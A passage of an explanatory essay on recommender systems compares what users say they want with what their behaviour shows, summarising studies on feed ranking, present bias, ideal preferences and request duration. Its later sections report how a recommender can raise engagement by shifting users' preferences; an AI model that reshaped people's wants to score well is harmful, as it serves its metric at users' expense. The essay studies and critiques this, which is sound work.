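| Language model, using the description | 0.650 | 0.571 |
| Language model, using both | 0.640 | 0.570 |

The best conventional method differs between the two columns. Descriptions of what people liked worked about as well as the five films they named, and took less time (a median of 67 seconds, against 174). Using both was not clearly better. A second description, written with the five chosen films in view, took 152 seconds and worked no better than the first.

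But five films are very little evidence, and a recommender with years of data on Hanna has much more. Ranking films by popularity also scored 0.624 on the random films, only 0.026 below the description. Each average in the table has a margin of error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so the small differences between the better methods are weak evidence that one is better than another.

Sanner and colleagues also tried to keep what people said and what they rated as consistent as possible. Knowing that people subscribe to some podcasts and then listen to others, for example, they collected people's descriptions and the films they named in the same sitting. For unseen films, the final test was another stated preference, people's guesses about whether they would enjoy each film. The study shows that people can describe their broad tastes well enough to predict these guesses, but not whether they would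 be glad to have watched the films.

Newer studies mostly don't repeat this test with people's own words. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (Ryu and Yanaka, 2025) compared general descriptions with reviews of particular items. Ryu and Yanaka first asked eight language models to predict a user's ratings of films, books and recipes from five earlier ratings. Adding the user's reviews of those five items improved the ordering of every model's predictions in all three areas. Film reviews helped even when the earlier films weren't much like the new one.

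In tests with two of the models, general descriptions worked significantly worse than the reviews. This fits the idea that people convey more by reacting to something specific than by summing up their taste, but the users didn't write the descriptions. Ryu and Yanaka had no dataset containing both kinds of text from the same people, so they used language models to summarise the reviews. Since a summary usually loses detail, the comparison is weak evidence of how well the users could have described themselves.

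*SteerEval* notes that most language profiles are machine-written, either from keywords in reviews or by a language model that has read a user's history. Most studies find that recommenders using such profiles are about as accurate as existing ones, and possibly better for new users. *Textual User Taste* (2026) describes a Spotify system that writes taste profiles for millions of listeners. Adding these profiles to the usual behavioural data improved one measure of predicting future tracks by 0.6% and one measure of search ranking by 2.2%. Written profiles can clearly hold useful information about taste, but that doesn't mean the listeners could have written them.

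### Which wants are easy to state?

Real requests are more varied than Hanna's. Kang, Condiff and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding How People Use Natural Language to Ask for Recommendations*, collected requests from users of the film site MovieLens over twelve days in May 2016. The site offered to help users find films and asked what they were looking for, and they could answer by speaking or typing.

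Kang and colleagues sorted the first requests into three groups. Objective requests name something people can check, such as a genre or an actor. Subjective requests depend on judgement, and navigation requests are for a particular film. In later requests, people refined what they had said, reworded it or started over. Spoken requests were typically longer and more conversational, so a typed request may leave out things the same person would have said aloud.

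Some requests were easy to make but hard to act on. *How do people ask for recommendations*, Max Harper's summary of the study he co-wrote, gives "movies with great acting" and "movies with open endings" as examples. Viewers could at least record whether a film has an open ending, although film databases seldom include this. Hardly anyone would ask for bad acting, and a request for "great acting" leaves open whose judgement should count.

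People also describe their situation and leave the system to work out what suits it. *An Empirical Study on Zero-Data Bootstrapping for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) includes a request from the discussion site Reddit by someone who is stuck at home with Covid and wants carefree films. Another person wants films in which the main character keeps meeting new friends, and gives *Into the Wild* as a perfect example. *If I like blank, what else will I like* examines a Reddit community for requests that start from an example. Giving an example saves people from explaining their taste, but it doesn't show which part of the example they mean. Someone who names *Into the Wild* could equally want films about surviving in the wilderness.

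Topics are among the easiest things to state, because people and recommenders use many of the same words for them. "History" is unclear in some cases, but it rules out most of what Hanna doesn't mean. Exclusions are easy to state too. Sanner's participants took a median of 38 seconds to describe the films they disliked, just over half the time they took for the films they liked, and wrote almost as much.

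Those dislikes didn't improve the recommendations. Sanner and colleagues' scoring method may partly explain this, because it penalized a film rated 1 no more than a film rated 2. For someone who asks never to see horror films, a single one near the top of the list could matter more than several dull comedies. *Textual User Taste* also reports difficulties with negation, so a system may struggle with an exclusion even when the user states it clearly.

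Tone is harder to describe. If Hanna had asked for "calmer" videos, she would still have had to decide whether a heated but serious debate about the local school was calm enough, though she could probably tell after watching ten seconds of it. Popowski and colleagues observe that people often discover a preference only when they see a post they feel strongly about. Requests for quality are also ambiguous, because a word like "good" can mean careful research to one viewer and beautiful photography to another.

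Proportion may be the hardest thing to put into words. Suppose 30 of every 100 videos in Hanna's feed are about politics, and 28 of those are quarrels. "Less politics" could mean 25 videos or 2, and she might be happiest with 6 if most of them covered the election. Scoring each video separately, as CTRL-Rec does, can't capture this, because she may want a sixth political video only if the first five weren't quarrels. To ask for the right amount, Hanna would also need to know how many political videos she gets now, and she has probably never counted.

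## Does behaviour show what people want better than words do?

Hanna has never counted the political videos in her feed, but the platform records each one and how many seconds she watched it. On an ordinary evening she reacts to a hundred or more videos without writing anything. If people mostly do what they want, the platform could learn more from that record than from her six-word request.

### The case for behaviour

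A recommender has to make a huge number of small choices. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* estimates that Twitter's 42 million or so daily users write about 400 million new posts a day, and that each person reads a few hundred. A one-sentence request can rule out most of those posts, but it doesn't specify which of the remaining many thousands to show. Clicks and viewing time can help with that choice because they are plentiful and relate to particular posts. Requests and survey answers are scarcer, partly because people seldom use the controls they have.

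Behaviour also shows wants that nobody would think to state. A man might stop to watch every video of someone restoring a rusty tool, unless it has music. He has never said this and might be surprised to hear it, but a few weeks of his viewing history would show it.

A record of behaviour takes no effort from the user and updates itself. A new mother who watches videos about getting babies to sleep will stop watching them once her baby sleeps through the night. If she had typed a request instead, it would stay in force until she remembered to delete it.

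Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose more than what they say. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) explain in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that what people say may not predict what they do, and that people in a study may give the answers they think the researchers want. Choosing also requires giving something up, such as the hour spent watching a documentary, whereas people can ask for documentaries without giving up that time.

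These are good reasons to expect past behaviour to predict future behaviour. But inferring what people want from what they do requires assuming that they generally do what they want, and most people can remember times when they didn't.

### A user of two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away.

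Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of feed use in which two systems share control of the user. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen, while system 2 is deliberate and thinks ahead. They treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, and assume that the platform wants to make users happy but can see only how long they stay.

Four quantities describe Hanna's session:

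- v̄ is the average value of a video to system 2, as long as system 2 is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could be doing in the time one video takes.
- q is the chance, after each video, that system 2 would like another.
- p is the chance that a video appeals to system 1, in which case she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality moreishness.

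Suppose W is 1, v̄ is 1.5 and q is 0.9. After each video, system 2 has a one-in-ten chance of losing interest, so its interest lasts 1/(1 − q) = 10 videos on average. Each video is worth 0.5 more to Hanna than what she would otherwise be doing, so her average total gain is 5.

Then system 2 is done, but Hanna can leave only when a video fails to appeal to system 1. If p is 0.75, there is a 75% chance that she watches one extra video, a 56% chance that she watches a second, and so on. These chances add up to p/(1 − p) = 3 extra videos. She gets nothing from them and loses W = 1 on each, so her session is worth 5 − 3 = 2. In general,

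value of a session = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length of a session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 can foresee all this, and it decides whether Hanna opens the app. If the value would be negative, she doesn't open it and the length is zero.

Now suppose the platform gradually makes its videos harder to leave, perhaps by ending each one on a small cliffhanger. In the third column of the table below, this change raises only p. In the last column, it also makes the videos better, adding 0.4 × p to their average value.

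| Moreishness (p) | Videos per session | Value if only p rises | Value if the videos also improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 | 3.3 |

In the third column, every change that lengthens Hanna's sessions makes them worth less to her. At 15 videos they are worth nothing, and if p rises any further she stops opening the app. The platform would record its best figures and then suddenly lose a keen user. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey" and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

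The last column shows that some appeals to impulse are good for Hanna, so making videos less tempting doesn't always help her. A platform that removed all such appeals would leave her with a value of 5 instead of 6. As p rises, the value of a session rises with its length until p = 0.5, then falls. Sessions keep getting longer until p reaches about 0.9, when she watches between 18 and 19 videos and again gets no overall value from the session.

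The model is a thought experiment with several crude assumptions. It treats every video after system 2 loses interest as worthless, and it leaves out how habits build up over months. It also counts only system 2's preferences as real, so it assumes that Hanna can't have wanted an unplanned hour of silly clips if system 2 had lost interest. But the argument requires only that people sometimes keep watching when they would prefer to stop. If so, even a platform with no interest in advertising money could harm its users by giving them more of what they watch.

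### The inversion problem

The platform could also have kept Hanna for 13 videos by finding videos on more varied subjects. Suppose p stays at zero and the added variety raises q from 0.9 to about 0.923. Her interest now lasts for 13 videos, and the session is worth 6.5, compared with 2 for the session of the same length with cliffhangers. The platform can't tell from length alone which of the two it has achieved.

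The same three researchers later wrote *The Inversion Problem* (2024) with Jens Ludwig, which *Behavior Latticing* (2026) cites in its work on inferring people's motives. They argue in the subtitle that algorithms "should infer mental state and not just predict behavior". An algorithm that predicts behaviour uses what Hanna has done to estimate what she will do next. To infer her state of mind, it would have to work backwards from the 13 videos to the p, q and v̄ that produced them, and many combinations would fit.

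More detailed data on behaviour can help narrow down what people want. In the model, system 2 decides whether to open the app, while system 1 can prolong a visit, so how often Hanna returns is better evidence of the app's value to her than how long she stays. In practice, though, people also open apps out of habit, sometimes without realising it.

### The best video may be a bad recommendation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) argue in *Recommendation and Temptation* that platforms often fail too when they recommend the videos people value most. When Netflix still posted DVDs, one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, and returned it unwatched four months later. The same person finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight.

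In their model, each item has an enrichment, which is its real value to the person, and a temptation, which is its immediate appeal. People choose whatever has the highest mixture of the two:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here λ (lambda) is the weight a person puts on enrichment. Anwar and colleagues assume that λ is higher when people rate an item afterwards than when they choose it. In their simulations, λ was typically about 0.25 for choosing and 0.75 for rating. The table applies these weights to Hanna on a tired evening, with invented scores out of ten. The puzzle game is on her phone but not on the platform.

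| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour-long video on the Black Death | 9 | 2 | 3.75 | 7.25 |
| Forty-second clip on Roman roads | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Party quarrel clip | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | 3.75 |
| Puzzle game | 1 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

If the platform offers only the Black Death video, as her request suggests, she plays the puzzle game and gets an enrichment of 1. If it offers only the quarrel, she watches it and gets 2. If it offers only the clip on Roman roads, she watches that instead of playing the game and gets 6. If it offers all three videos, she picks the quarrel, so in this model an extra recommendation can harm her even though she is free to ignore it.

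The right recommendation also depends on what else she could do. Suppose the alternative to the feed is an early night, with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 4, which gives it a choice score of 5.25. The Roman clip would keep her up, so the platform does best to offer the Black Death video, because she will turn it down and go to bed. Anwar and colleagues give the similar example of a student who should be revising for an exam, and say that a platform might do best to recommend nothing.

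They prove that the best strategy, given full information, is to recommend in each round the item with the highest expected enrichment after accounting for the alternatives. In simulations with 1,000 users, this strategy did better than four simpler ones. Ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings when the platform's items were more enriching than the alternatives, because it kept people away from those alternatives. So following people's behaviour can serve them better than following their opinions, even in a model built to show the limits of engagement.

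Anwar and colleagues also tested the method on MovieLens. That dataset contains ratings but no record of which films people turned down, so they simulated the choices and estimated temptation from them. The test therefore shows that the method works if people behave as the model assumes. They expect the method to suit Netflix or YouTube better than X or Instagram, where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it.

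The assumption about ratings matters most for requests, because people rate something after watching it, whereas Hanna wrote her request beforehand. Nothing in the model implies that she weighs enrichment as heavily when she asks as when she looks back. But the model does show how a sincere request could leave her worse off even if the system interpreted it perfectly, as when she asked for documentaries, got them, and spent the evening on a puzzle game.

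### What Twitter users thought of their feeds

Milli and colleagues compared behaviour with people's opinions on a real platform. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed, because a ranked feed full of angry tweets might only mean that the person follows angry people.

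Participants saw the tweets in random order and said what emotions each one expressed, what emotions it made them feel, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about that side. The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one in standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers about the chronological feed were spread. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small.

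| Measure | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

Readers felt angrier after reading the tweets in the engagement feed, but also slightly happier. Overall, they wanted that feed's tweets a little more than the chronological ones, so behaviour was a reasonable guide in general. On politics, however, the ranking picked tweets that people said they wanted less. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so a company that looked only at time would have missed this problem.

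Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by what people said. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring. The resulting feeds were happier than the engagement feeds and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile.

But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by people on the other political side. The new feeds contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much as before towards the other. So when someone like Hanna asks for less shouting, she may mostly mean less shouting at people like her.

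This drawback may be smaller on a real platform. The simulated feeds drew on only about twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to promote. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, instead of at random, they greatly reduced the hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. But nobody used these feeds, so we don't know whether people would have enjoyed them or returned to them. The participants were also younger than Twitter users generally, and a larger share of them were Democrats.

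People in the study rated tweets they had just read, so the study is better evidence for asking people about posts than for asking them to describe the feed they want.

### Some behaviour is more considered than other behaviour

A later study of the same platform, by then called X, suggests that particular kinds of behaviour cause the trouble. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users about their values, using a standard list of 19 that includes caring, tradition and personal achievement. They then used a language model to classify the posts in the users' feeds by the values expressed.

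The researchers compared how each person ranked the values with the order in which the values appeared in posts. They scored the match from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the exact reverse). Posts from accounts people had chosen to follow scored 0.30 on average, but the values that the ranking promoted from among those posts scored −0.15. People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, and the ranking then favoured posts that didn't.

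| What people did with a post | Match with values, Democrats | Match with values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposted it | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liked it | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replied to it | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People reply to argue as well as to agree. X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like, so Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which users argue with posts they object to and the ranking then shows them more such posts. A predicted reply also helped put Hanna's quarrel clip at the top of her feed.

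The loop remains a hypothesis. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded reactions, so those figures rest on few cases, and the study didn't test what would happen if replies counted for less. Democrats' feeds matched their values less well than Republicans' did, and in a repeat of the study the match for Republicans was slightly positive. Still, following an account and reposting are also behaviour, and they agreed fairly well with what people said they cared about. A platform could give more weight to such actions without asking users to write requests.

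### Young adults design a news feed

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who got news from social media to explain the difference between what they said they wanted and what their behaviour showed.

In a survey, participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react to them as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them, according to how much they would like similar posts in their ideal feed. Participants gave their coins mainly to posts from reliable sources, such as established newspapers and fact-checkers, but their reactions showed no such preference.

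These results don't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues invited only people who had one to the interviews. They also defined the gap loosely. A participant qualified by reacting to low-quality news after giving that kind of post one coin or none. But splitting ten coins evenly among eight posts would give each only 1.25, so giving a post one coin doesn't show that a participant wanted never to see that kind of post again.

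In the interviews, each participant designed a feed for one of three imaginary people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They named the values the feed should serve, then chose and ordered posts from a set of 15, explaining their decisions as they went. Participants often mentioned accuracy and a balance of viewpoints, but only five mentioned entertainment. Finally, they compared their feed with one that ranked the same posts by their Facebook reactions. The participants' feeds resembled this engagement feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did, and most participants found their own more satisfying.

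When asked why the two differed, participants mostly blamed the platforms. They said controversy attracts reactions, platforms make money from those reactions, and a small number of very active users have too much influence on what everyone sees. One participant had liked a single conspiracy post and was then shown many more.

Some of this is probably right, but it can't fully explain their own results. The researchers chose the eight posts in the survey, so no platform was pushing low-quality news at participants when they reacted to it. The one-minute limit may have encouraged snap reactions. Participants may also have reacted to some posts because they disagreed with them, which wouldn't conflict with the coins.

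Kim and colleagues had participants design a feed for somebody else so that they wouldn't try to make themselves look good, but this also invites participants to think about what that person ought to see rather than what they would want to see. This may help explain why these feeds contained about as many opposing views as the engagement feed, whereas Milli and colleagues found that following people's preferences for their own feeds reduced opposing views. Another possible reason is that Kim and colleagues deliberately included a mixture of political views in the set of 15 posts.

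Four participants ended up with feeds much like the engagement feed. Two had decided to think like a company that wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted a trustworthy, educational feed but didn't know which sources were reliable, so they chose posts that caught their attention. A recommender with data on which sources were reliable could have used their stated preference to build a better feed than the one they chose themselves.

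### When words and behaviour disagree

Suppose that a month after her request, Hanna still watches almost every clip of a party quarrel in her feed. The clips may appeal to her impulses, in which case her request is the better guide. She may instead enjoy them, feel slightly ashamed of it, and have asked for something more respectable, or she may watch them only because her colleagues will be discussing them at lunch. Each explanation fits both her request and her viewing record, so another month of the same behaviour wouldn't help the platform choose between them.

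Her words and her behaviour may not conflict. When she watches a quarrel, she is choosing among the videos she is shown, while her request was about which videos to show her. Similarly, someone who eats every biscuit in the house can ask their partner not to buy more without contradicting themselves.

The two kinds of evidence therefore suit different decisions. Hanna's words are more useful for deciding what her feed should contain and how it should change, because her viewing history shows only how she responded to the old mixture. Her behaviour is more useful for choosing among four hundred history videos, or for learning that she prefers short ones after a late shift. It can also show that a request isn't working. If she skips every long history video for three weeks, including at weekends, the platform has good reason to ask her about the request, but less reason to drop it without asking,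 since she may just dislike the videos it picked.

The platform would need more evidence to decide between Hanna's request and her viewing record, such as whether she is glad the next day that she watched the quarrels. Her answer would be another statement, but at least it would be about clips she had seen.

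## Do people still want later what they asked for?

Hanna wrote her request on a Sunday afternoon, and on Wednesday night she scrolled past the hour-long documentary on the Black Death that she had asked for. Perhaps she asks for more serious videos than she ever chooses when she sits down to watch. Perhaps she just wasn't in the mood for it that night. If months had passed since the request, the feed may have changed her tastes. The skipped video would look the same in the platform's records in all three cases, but the platform should respond to each one differently.

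### Serious films for later, light films for tonight

In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) had people choose between "highbrow" and "lowbrow" films that they would actually watch. Some people chose each film just before watching it. Others chose all their films at once, including some they would watch days later. According to *Procrastination Talk* (2014), a set of lecture slides, the 24 films on offer included *Schindler's List* and *Four Weddings and a Funeral*.

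People who chose in advance picked more highbrow films. The Washington Times' *Spinach films* (2010) quotes an account of what seems to be the same experiment, in which people watched one film straight away, another two days later and a third two days after that. Most included *Schindler's List* among their three films, but most didn't choose it for the first day.

The blog post *four weddings and discount rate* (2009) gives figures for a similar choice, which the blogger heard in a talk by the economist David Laibson. About 60% of people chose the lowbrow film to watch that night, but about 60% chose the highbrow one to watch in a week. The blogger was writing from memory, so the figures are approximate.

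The desire for variety explains part of the result. People who buy six yoghurts at once seldom buy six strawberry ones. Read and colleagues predicted and found that people likewise mixed the two kinds of film more when they chose several together. A request to a feed is similar, because it covers many evenings. But variety alone doesn't explain why people would save the serious film for a later day.

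Economists usually explain the delay by present bias, the extra weight people give to whatever happens now. In an example from Laibson's lecture slides (2010), a reward loses about half its value if it comes one period from now instead of immediately, and only about 5% more for each further period. Suppose a period is a day. The clip on Roman roads gives Hanna 4 points of pleasure as she watches. The documentary gives her 1 point as she watches, because she is tired, and 5 points the next day, when she has something interesting to think about.

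- For tonight, the clip is worth 4 and the documentary 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5, so she picks the clip.
- For an evening next week, the clip is worth 4 and the documentary 1 + 0.95 × 5 = 5.75, so she asks for the documentary. (The week's wait lowers both values by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the comparison.)

The next week, she picks the clip again. Her tastes haven't changed, and on Sunday she would sincerely make the same request.

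Picking the light film isn't necessarily a lapse, though. Farrell (2004), in *More on Netflix*, published an email from a reader, Hunt Stilwell, who doubted that films can be vices and virtues the way cigarettes and exercise can. He couldn't see what harm a silly film does, apart from wasting some time.

### What happened to the DVDs people ordered

Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for the same pattern among customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers kept an ordered list of films they wanted to see, and Quickflix sent the next one whenever they returned a film. For a flat monthly fee, they could keep up to three films at home for as long as they liked. The data covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals between March and June 2006.

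The researchers measured how worthy a film was using ratings by 145 American volunteers, who scored films both as "should" films, which offer mainly long-term benefits, and as "want" films, which offer mainly immediate ones. The researchers subtracted the "want" score from the "should" score, then used features such as genre and age to estimate the result for the rest of the catalogue. *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 documentary about the war in New Guinea, scored highest.

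Customers did keep the worthier films longer, but the difference was small. Milkman and colleagues estimated that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*, a film near the other end of the scale. They also examined 11,964 pairs of films that customers had ordered one after the other. When the worthier film came first on the list, customers returned the pair in reverse order 13.3% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the lighter film came first. The true difference is probably larger, because in some pairs the second film arrived after the customer had watched the first. Customers may also have returned some films unwatched, like the copy of *Lawrence of Arabia* in Anwar and colleagues' example.

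The results by genre are mildly encouraging for Hanna. Documentaries had by far the highest "should" scores, yet customers kept them only about 1% longer than otherwise similar films, a difference that could easily be chance. Customers kept foreign films about 5% longer, so the effort of reading subtitles after work may matter as much as how worthy a film is.

The pattern was weaker among customers who had rented more films. For someone one standard deviation above the average number of rentals, the effect of a film's score on how long they kept it was nearly 40% smaller. These customers still ordered serious films at least as often as before. One subscriber who commented on Farrell's post had solved the problem by never having more than one "virtue" film at home.

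Milkman and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn to control their present bias. They also use it to argue against another explanation, that people sensibly keep a serious film at home until they are in the mood for it. If waiting were sensible, they argue, people wouldn't do it less with experience. But experienced customers may have learned to predict when they will be in the mood and ordered their films to fit. In a separate survey, 121 people explained why they had returned films in reverse order. Of these, 64.5% said the light film was more appealing at the time, and 31.4% said they were saving the serious one for when they felt like it, so they still wanted to watch it.

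### Recommending what people would ideally read

Rental records show when people returned a film, but not whether they were glad to have seen it. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked people how they felt afterwards.

The researchers first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read various news articles, how much they would "ideally" want to, and how likely they were to read each article now and to save it for later. They then used the answers about 42 articles to train models to predict how much a person would actually and ideally want to read ten others.

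In the main experiment, 6,488 new people answered the same "now" and "later" questions about the 42 articles. Each person then received one recommendation from the ten unseen articles. Some got the article that one model predicted they would actually want most, others got the article that a second model predicted they would ideally want most, and the rest got a random one. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people in the first two groups for whom the two models disagreed. For example, the "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the "actual" model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

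| Measure (on a seven-point scale unless stated) | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Company has my best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

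People enjoyed the "ideal" articles less but felt better off for having read them. Choosing articles by people's ideals also reduced immediate appeal only slightly. In the training data, these articles scored about 15 points higher (out of 100) on what people ideally wanted and about 4 points lower on what they actually wanted.

Everyone had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it. This makes the comparison fairer, because otherwise the "ideal" group's ratings would have come only from the minority who were keen enough to click. But on a real platform, people don't benefit from articles they skip, and they would skip more of the "ideal" ones. The experiment can't show whether a feed of those articles would still leave them better off.

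The ratings also came minutes after a single short article. Someone who has just read tips about saving may say the article made them better off because such tips are supposed to help, yet never save any money. The researchers chose the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal wishes for them differed so much, so a typical feed would probably show smaller effects. The willingness to pay was also hypothetical. The study is still better evidence than the film experiments that people can be right about what they will later approve of, because it started with a prediction of their ideals and measured how they felt after reading.

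### How long should a request last?

Khambatta and colleagues collected each person's wishes and later ratings in one sitting. But Hanna's request has to keep working at breakfast, during late shifts and on holidays, and her six words include no instructions for those times.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes a recommender that would take requests for a particular moment, such as "I need something light but not mindless", and learn which kinds of content a person endorses at different times. It would also ask people to rate items a few days after seeing them. Nobody has tested this design, and Forethought warns that people may struggle to judge afterwards what was useful to them.

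A request needs conditions, which determine when it applies, and a duration, which determines when it ends. If Hanna had spelled them out, her request might have looked like this:

| What she wants | When it applies | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer party quarrels | Always | When she cancels it |
| News about the local election | Always | After the vote |
| Long history videos | Weekends and free evenings | When she cancels it |
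| Something short and calm | After a late shift | The next morning |

Hardly anyone would fill in such a table, so a system has to guess how long a request should last. If it treats a lasting wish as a wish for one evening, Hanna will notice the quarrels coming back and have to repeat herself. The opposite mistake is harder to spot. If she asks for nothing sad after a funeral, meaning only that night, and the system applies the request for a year, she won't know which films she missed.

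This difference matters most for exclusions. When the feed offers Hanna a documentary at a bad moment, she can see it and object, but she can't object when it leaves out a debate about her daughter's school, because she doesn't know the debate is missing. So a system should usually bring exclusions up for review sooner than requests for more of something. But a man who has stopped drinking and asks never to see alcohol would be much worse off if the exclusion ended by itself than if it lasted too long.

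A short fixed limit, such as the three days a Dear Algo request lasts, removes forgotten requests. But it doesn't account for conditions, and Hanna would have to ask for her weekend documentaries again every week.

A system could let a request fade instead. In the earlier example with Hanna's five items, suppose the system combines places and gives her request a weight of 0.7. If that weight halves every month, it falls below 0.25 after about six weeks, and the quarrel clip returns to first place. Hanna would see quarrels at the top of her feed again without having changed anything, and might reasonably conclude that the system had never understood her.

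Behaviour can help a recommender learn the conditions under which someone wants something, as long as the system doesn't average over them. Suppose it offers Hanna a long history video every evening for four weeks. She watches six of the eight offered at weekends and none of the twenty offered on weekdays. Her overall rate of 21% suggests a lukewarm interest, but she is very interested at weekends.

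### When the feed changes what people want

Even a well-timed request can go out of date, because the feed can change what people want. Someone who sees party quarrels every night for a year may come to find calm political reporting dull. Such a change could help a platform that trains its recommender to keep people engaged over months, because people who have come to like what the feed has plenty of are easy to satisfy.

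*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) presents a way to check, before releasing a recommender, whether it would change users' preferences. A model learns from past interactions how people's preferences respond to what they see, then predicts how those preferences would change under the new recommender. The method rates the same recommendations by three sets of preferences: the ones users would have after using the recommender, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed from random recommendations. A recommender that does well only by the first set has probably succeeded by changing what its users want.

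The penalty adds the other two ratings to the recommender's training, so the recommender is no longer rewarded for a change that people's earlier selves would dislike. The table shows results for simulated users. The recommenders trained on the model's estimates, but the ratings use the users' true preferences.

| Preferences used for the rating | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| After using the recommender | 6.40 | 5.48 |
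| At the start | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| After random recommendations | −1.83 | 4.43 |

Without the penalty, the recommender scored best when rated by the preferences it had helped create and very badly when rated by the other two. The penalty lowered that first rating by about 14%. The model's estimates were good enough to train on but not always accurate. For the recommender without a penalty, it estimated the last rating at +1.48 instead of −1.83, so a company relying on it would have underestimated the problem. Real people's preferences are also harder to measure than simulated ones, and no company can check its estimates against the true values.

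The method also needs a standard for which changes are acceptable, and neither of its baselines is neutral. Hanna's starting preferences already reflect a year of quarrels, and hardly anyone would choose a random feed to show who they might have become.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines this problem in general terms. The Markov decision process, a common mathematical model of decisions, has a single reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives the value of taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. The paper replaces it with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ represents the person's preferences at the time. An action can then be good by one set of preferences and bad by another, and it can also change the person's preferences.

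Suppose Hanna's platform is choosing among three feeds. The values, out of ten, are invented.

| Feed | Effect on Hanna | Value by her old preferences | Value by her new preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and calm news | None | 7 | 7 |
| Party quarrels | She grows fonder of quarrels | 3 | 9 |
| An introduction to jazz | She grows fond of jazz | 3 | 9 |

The quarrels and the jazz both score higher than the history if the platform goes by her new preferences, but it offers neither if it goes by her old ones. Most people would welcome a change toward jazz and worry about one toward quarrels, even though the numbers are identical. If the platform refused to change her preferences, she would never discover jazz. The paper compares eight definitions of serving a person well in this setting, and concludes that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

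A request can supply some of the missing information. If Hanna writes "help me get into jazz", she has approved that change in advance, whereas she never asked to become fonder of quarrels. A recommender that held her to her starting preferences would be working against her request. But the request only helps if it came from her own considered wishes, and after a year of quarrels she might ask for more of them just as sincerely. Ratings after the fact have the same weakness, because a system trained for months to make people say they feel better off could succeed partly by changing what they count as better off.

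### What a skipped documentary shows

Given the findings above, Hanna's skipping the Black Death video is very weak evidence that she didn't want it. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, 60% of people turned down the "ideal" article. People felt better off with an "ideal" article than with an "actual" one, and the size of that benefit didn't detectably differ between those who chose to read and those who declined. Among people who turned down their recommendation, those who then had to read an "ideal" article were also more willing to read similar ones in future than those who had to read an "actual" one. The researchers hadn't predicted this last result, so it needs repeating, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if people turned down only what they didn't want.

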